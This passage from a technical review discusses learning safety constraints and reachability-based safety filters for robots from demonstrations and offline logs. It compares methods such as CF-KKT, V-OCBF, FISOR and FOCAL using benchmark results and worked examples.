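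The results are nevertheless good. In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues divided the area where the predicted and true unsafe regions overlap by the total area they cover. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. For regions of equal size, these scores mean that about 83% and 60% of each region overlaps the other. The score mainly measures whether a method puts the unsafe region in the right place, because they marked the 15% of positions with the highest predicted risk as unsafe for every method, regardless of the size of the region it had learned.

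A planner spent 4% to 9% of its time in violation when it used CF-KKT's constraints, and 14% to 21% when it used ICSDICE's. On five MuJoCo tasks, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% relative to ICSDICE, although ICSDICE had four times as much additional data from other policies.

Knowing the form of the constraint makes the problem much easier. When Zhang and colleagues assumed a limit of the form x ≥ θ, a related method needed only one expert trajectory on Half-Cheetah to estimate θ as −2.98, close to the true value of −3. On Ant, where the true value is also −3, it estimated −2.05, which is too strict but safe. ICSDICE estimated −3.99 on Ant, which would let the robot go almost a full unit into the forbidden area.

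### Safe behaviour under the wrong constraint

A policy can have a low violation rate on its training task even if the learner has misidentified the forbidden region. Suppose the obstacle on the short route is in the third cell, but the learner marks the first cell as forbidden instead. The robot takes the detour and has a violation rate of 0%. If a new task starts it in the second cell, it may drive into the obstacle.

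Liu and colleagues tested BC2L, MECL and VICRL on a 7×7 grid with four different layouts of forbidden cells. The methods mostly learned policies that matched the expert's, but the constraints they recovered differed significantly from the true ones. Most were too large, despite the penalties that MECL and VICRL use to keep constraints small. An oversized constraint is safe on the original task but could make a new task impossible.

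A learned penalty could often reproduce the experts' behaviour more simply than an inferred constraint, so a major reason to infer the constraint is to reuse it on new tasks. Liu and colleagues' survey gives an example in which the forbidden route earns 10, the allowed route earns 9, and the experts always take the allowed one. A penalty of 1.5 explains this by reducing the forbidden route's value to 8.5. But if the allowed route earns only 8 in a new environment, a learner with the penalty takes the forbidden route, while a learner with the constraint still avoids it. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise conclude that learning a correction to the reward is simpler but may not keep a policy safe in a new environment.

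However, an inferred constraint may not transfer safely to a different robot. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that safe demonstrations can't distinguish states in which the robot has already failed from states in which failure is inevitable, because an expert who never fails never enters either kind. They show that under idealised conditions, with exact optimisation and some randomness in the expert's behaviour, ICRL recovers the set containing both kinds of state, which depends on the robot's dynamics.

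For example, the drone under a 2 m ceiling can still stop in time at a height of 1.5 m if it is rising at 3 m/s, but not if it is rising at 3.5 m/s. A constraint learned from its safe flights would allow the first state and forbid the second, which is useful for the same drone. A second drone that could brake only half as hard would hit the ceiling from both states, even though the learned constraint allows the first.

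Anwar and colleagues report that their learned constraints did transfer to agents with different bodies. The two findings are compatible if the constraint depends mainly on position and the robots can stop quickly. For fast or heavy robots, a test of transfer has to include speed. Zhang and colleagues measured overlap only for a stationary robot, which can avoid failure from any safe position by staying there. Their score therefore doesn't show whether the learned constraint correctly grows with speed.

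## Safety filters and safe regions learned from logged data

Most of the safety filters tested with safe-control-gym need equations of motion to work out which states are safe. Most methods tested on DSRL need only a log, but they limit an episode's total cost and don't try to prevent every violation. A few recent methods try to learn from logs alone which states still allow a robot to avoid all violations. If this works, an engineer could protect a machine that has years of operating records but no accurate model.

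### The worst moment still ahead

Let ℓ(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. It is negative during a violation. The value to learn, B(x), is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. If B(x) is at least zero, the robot can avoid violations indefinitely. Control theorists call the calculation of B(x) Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

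While the drone is climbing under a 2 m ceiling, ℓ is its distance below the ceiling and B is the barrier function its filter used.

B also satisfies a recursion, which helps when there is no simple formula for it:

$$B(x) = \min\big\{\ell(x),\; \max_u B(x')\big\}$$

Here x′ is the state that follows action u. A state's value is the worse of its current margin and the best value the robot can reach next.

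Suppose a car is on flat ground, where it can stay or roll onto an icy slope that leads only to a ditch. The margins are 1 on flat ground, 1 on the slope and −1 in the ditch. The ditch has a value of −1, so the slope's value is min(1, −1) = −1, even though its margin is the same as flat ground's. The flat ground should have a value of 1, because the car can stay there.

However, the equation for flat ground is B = min{1, max(B, −1)}, and any number from −1 to 1 satisfies it. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ just below 1:

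$$B(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma \min\big\{\ell(x),\; \max_u B(x')\big\}$$

With γ = 0.99, the only solution is 1 for flat ground, −0.98 for the slope and −1 for the ditch. However, discounting can make a certain accident look avoidable if it is far enough ahead. If the slope took k steps to slide down, the value at the top would be 1 − 2γᵏ, which is positive once k reaches 69.

### Actions the log doesn't contain

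As in offline Q-learning, the maximum over actions favours untried actions whose values are overestimated. If every logged car on the slope steered straight ahead, the network has no data there on braking or turning and must extrapolate their values. If 20 untried actions all have a true value of −0.98 and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.6, the highest estimate averages about 0.14. The slope then looks safe, and the states that lead to it may look safe too.

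Using only the logged actions avoids these guesses, but averaging over those actions makes the result too pessimistic. A state would look dangerous if past drivers usually crashed from it, even if a few escaped.

Expectile regression is a compromise that fits the network only to logged outcomes but gives more weight to errors in one direction. At an expectile level τ of 0.9, an estimate that is too low counts nine times as much as one that is equally too high. Suppose a tenth of the logged actions in some state lead to a value of 1 and the rest to −1. Ignoring the discount, the average is −0.8, the 0.9 expectile is 0 and the 0.99 expectile is 0.83. A higher level gets closer to the correct value of 1, but it also gives more weight to rare outcomes that were only luck.

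### V-OCBF: a filter from a log

*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to learn a control barrier function (CBF), B. It trains one network on the discounted recursion with expectile regression and a second to predict the robot's motion. At run time, a policy cloned from the log proposes an action. The filter uses both networks to calculate how fast B would fall, then changes the action as little as possible to satisfy the usual CBF condition.

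They keep the motion network out of the barrier's training because it would have to predict the results of unlogged actions. In their test, training the barrier with the network lowered the share of safe episodes from 98.3% to 94.6%. Replacing the network with the true equations at run time raised the share to 99.5%.

The main test simulates a vehicle that moves at a constant 0.6 units per second, can turn at up to 1 radian per second, and must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.2. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.6, so a vehicle heading straight for the obstacle's centre must start turning at least 0.53 units from the centre. If it gets any closer before turning, a collision is certain even if it hasn't touched the obstacle yet. A second task puts a boat in a river whose current reaches twice the boat's top speed, so the boat must steer around obstacles early.

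The table gives the share of episodes with a violation. NCBF, iDBF and CCBF are earlier methods for learning barrier functions from logs, and they filter the same cloned policy.

| Method | Vehicle: unsafe episodes | Vehicle: reward | Boat: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 51.1% | 20.5 | not reported |
| BEAR-Lag | 34.9% | 13.9 | 28.3% |
| COptiDICE | 31.1% | 15.3 | 12.1% |
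| NCBF | 7.5% | 44.6 | 11.6% |
| iDBF | 7.1% | 48.2 | not reported |
| CCBF | 6.4% | 49.7 | not reported |
| FISOR | 4.2% | 52.3 | 14.2% |
| V-OCBF | 1.7% | 54.9 | 2.4% |

V-OCBF is clearly the safest method on both tasks. The vehicle's reward is less informative because it stops accumulating after a collision, so it also partly measures safety.

Expectile regression explains only part of the lead. With τ = 0.5, which is ordinary averaging, 3.5% of the vehicle's episodes were unsafe, still fewer than with any other method. Some of the advantage may come from the safety signal, because V-OCBF learns from a continuous margin, such as the distance to the obstacle, while DSRL's logs record only a cost. The vehicle's log is also unusually informative. Tayal and colleagues collected it by steering at random from 1,500 random starting points, so it should contain many crashes and escapes.

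They also used DSRL's logs for Safety-Gymnasium's five velocity tasks, where V-OCBF had the fewest violations of the methods they compared. On HalfCheetah, it earned a reward of about 680 with no violations. The Lagrangian version of PPO that Ji and colleagues trained online earned 3,025, also with no violations. If the episodes were equally long, V-OCBF earned less than a quarter of the reward available within the speed limit.

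### What is proved about V-OCBF

If B satisfies the undiscounted recursion exactly, a state's value is never higher than the best value reachable in one step. So from any state with B ≥ 0, some action leads to another state with B ≥ 0. Neither state is a violation, because the margin is never below B. Tayal and colleagues call this guarantee one-step forward invariance, and they claim it only for an exact barrier function and exact derivatives. They write that the learned barrier "is not a formally verified certificate".

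Discounting alone can make the argument fail. A vehicle heading straight for the obstacle from 0.45 units away is certain to collide. With the paper's listed discount factor (0.99) and time step (0.01 seconds), the discounted value of turning as hard as possible is about +0.02, so even a perfect solution of the training equation would count this state as safe. The filter can still prevent many such collisions, because it starts to correct actions before B reaches zero.

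The filter can also violate the CBF condition, at a high penalty, because Tayal and colleagues add a slack variable to ensure that the optimisation always has a solution. They report that this variable stayed close to zero.

The remaining evidence is experimental. Cutting the motion network's training to a quarter tripled its average prediction error but lowered the share of safe vehicle episodes only to 96.3%. Adding noise of up to 20% to the filtered action kept the share near 98%. These are encouraging signs of robustness, but they come from one simple task.

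### FISOR: aiming for no violations

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, had already used the same recursion to train a policy. Their method, FISOR, reverses the sign, so a positive value means the robot can't avoid a violation. They call the states with values of zero or less the feasible region.

To aim for zero violations, FISOR learns a reachability value instead of requiring the expected total cost to be zero. Total cost is never negative, so safe states would sit exactly at the limit, and any small overestimate would make them look unsafe. A reachability value can be clearly negative in a safe state, which leaves room for error. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the reachability value with a total-cost estimate, FISOR's average reward on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks fell from 0.39 to −0.03.

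DSRL doesn't include the distance to danger, so they assign −1 to every safe step and 25 to every unsafe one. The large value for unsafe steps offsets the discount, so with γ = 0.99, a state still counts as infeasible when an unavoidable violation is up to 324 steps ahead. The large value also makes the expectile stricter. If a state's safe actions have a value of −1 and its unsafe ones 25, the state counts as feasible at τ = 0.9 only if nearly three-quarters of its logged actions are safe.

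FISOR trains its policy by weighted behaviour cloning. Inside the feasible region, it copies logged actions that it rates as safe, giving more weight to those with high estimated reward. Outside that region, it ignores reward and favours actions that reduce future violations. At run time, it generates 16 candidate actions and takes the one it rates as safest.

Without the recovery behaviour outside the safe region, costs exceeded the limit on five of six car tasks, and on CarButton1 the normalised cost rose from 0.26 to 4.61. A policy that started in a correctly identified safe region and stayed there would never need recovery, so these robots probably spent a lot of time outside the region.

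FISOR met the cost limit on all 26 tasks tested, but the limits allowed an average total cost per episode of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 in the other suites. Its cost was zero to two decimal places on only seven tasks. On CarPush2, its normalised cost of 0.89 counts as safe but means an average cost of 8.9 per episode.

### FOCAL and its hazard estimates

FOCAL, introduced in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, estimates danger as FISOR does but changes how the policy uses the estimate. FISOR's weight on an action grows exponentially with the action's estimated advantage, which is how much more reward it is expected to bring than usual. Overestimating the advantage by 1 multiplies the weight by about 20, up to a cap. FOCAL instead adjusts actions using the gradient of the reward estimate in feasible states and of the hazard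 estimate in infeasible ones, while keeping them close to the logged actions.

Like LSPC, FOCAL generates actions from latent vectors. It draws these vectors from a wide range when the agent is far from danger and keeps them close to the centre when danger is near. On CarGoal1, this gave a normalised cost of 0.80, compared with 1.36 to 1.63 for three fixed ranges. FOCAL also acts faster than FISOR, whose diffusion policy refines each action repeatedly. A thousand steps of the Walker2d velocity task took 1.4 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 seconds with FISOR.

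On the same tasks and limits, FOCAL earns a higher average reward than FISOR on Safety-Gymnasium (0.47 against 0.33) and Bullet-Safety-Gym (0.54 against 0.39), and about the same in driving. One likely reason is that FOCAL picks the most rewarding of the candidates it rates as safe, while FISOR picks the safest.

The FOCAL paper also compares the hazard estimates with actual outcomes. On three tasks, FOCAL had rated the chosen action as safe in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that preceded or included a violation. Some of these ratings may have been right at the time, because the policy could have made a mistake later. The reported rates imply that about a sixth of all steps on CarCircle preceded or included a violation. But the main results list a cost of 0.00 for that task, so the two evaluations evidently differed.

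### What the near-zero rewards mean

On CarButton1, FOCAL's reward of −0.01 is slightly below that of the worst recorded trajectory, so the policy does almost nothing useful. It still incurs an average cost of 7.2 per episode (0.72 normalised), so it isn't strictly safe either.

It would be easy to read this as the price of strict safety, but results for other methods and tasks suggest a more complicated explanation. Each entry gives reward, with normalised cost in parentheses:

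| Task | Behaviour cloning | CDT | LSPC | FISOR | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.01 (6.19) | 0.17 (7.05) | −0.04 (3.36) | −0.02 (0.26) | −0.01 (0.72) |
| SwimmerVelocity | 0.38 (2.98) | 0.67 (1.47) | 0.62 (0.62) | −0.04 (0.00) | 0.13 (0.00) |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.97 (17.93) | 0.97 (0.55) | 0.98 (0.31) | 0.89 (0.00) | 0.95 (0.00) |

On CarButton1, behaviour cloning ignores safety and still earns almost no reward, and CDT earns only 0.17 while incurring seven times the cost limit. Most of the missing reward therefore comes from the difficulty of learning the task from this log. The task doesn't require trading safety for reward, because the person in Papadopoulos and Vouros's study earned more than unconstrained PPO without a single violation.

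The loss of reward from strict safety is clearer on SwimmerVelocity. LSPC earned a reward of 0.62 within the cost limit, although its cost varied widely between training runs, while FOCAL brought the cost to zero and earned 0.13. On HalfCheetahVelocity, FOCAL also had zero cost but gave up almost no reward. How much reward is lost depends on the task and on how well the logged data covers safe ways of doing it.

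### What a guarantee would require

The first requirement is a log that contains both safe and unsafe states. If a log contains no violations, FISOR's labels are all −1, and the recursion gives every state a value of −1, which classifies every state as safe. This case is hard to test with DSRL because, according to the FOCAL paper, zero-cost trajectories make up less than 3% of the datasets it considered for such a test.

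In the paper, FOCAL was instead trained on the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost. Its cost stayed at zero on three velocity tasks. Its reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on Ant and from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper, but barely changed on HalfCheetah. FOCAL became more cautious when the data contained less unsafe behavior, but these trajectories still included violations, so the result doesn't show what would happen without any.

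A guarantee also needs a bound on the worst error. Suppose the estimate of B is never wrong by more than ε, and the robot always takes the action with the highest estimated next value. It may overrate that action by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so the true value can fall by 2ε at each step. With an error of 1 cm, a true value of 1 m could fall to zero in 50 steps. Neither method has even this bound. The theorems in the FOCAL paper limit how far training moves an action from the logged one and how strongly estimation errors disturb the policy's updates, but they don't limit the errors themselves. For V-OCBF's motion network, Tayal and colleagues report an average error, not a bound on the largest.

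Because small errors can accumulate, the most useful check is whether the filter keeps the robot inside the learned region from every state in it. Yin and colleagues developed a certificate that checks this for their filter on linear systems. It searches all starting states in the region and all proposed actions for the combination that takes the next state furthest outside. The exact search is hard, so they propose a simpler problem whose solution bounds the worst case. If the bound rules out leaving the region, the filter is safe. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive. The search needs the system's equations, which a user with only a log doesn't have. A learned model could replace them only if it came with a reliable error bound.

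Testing can't rule out violations. FISOR's and FOCAL's scores come from 60 episodes per task. Even if all 60 were free of violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as one episode in 20, at 95% confidence. V-OCBF's 2,500 test episodes could have lowered that limit to about one in 800 if none had been unsafe. Testing also requires running a policy that may be unsafe.
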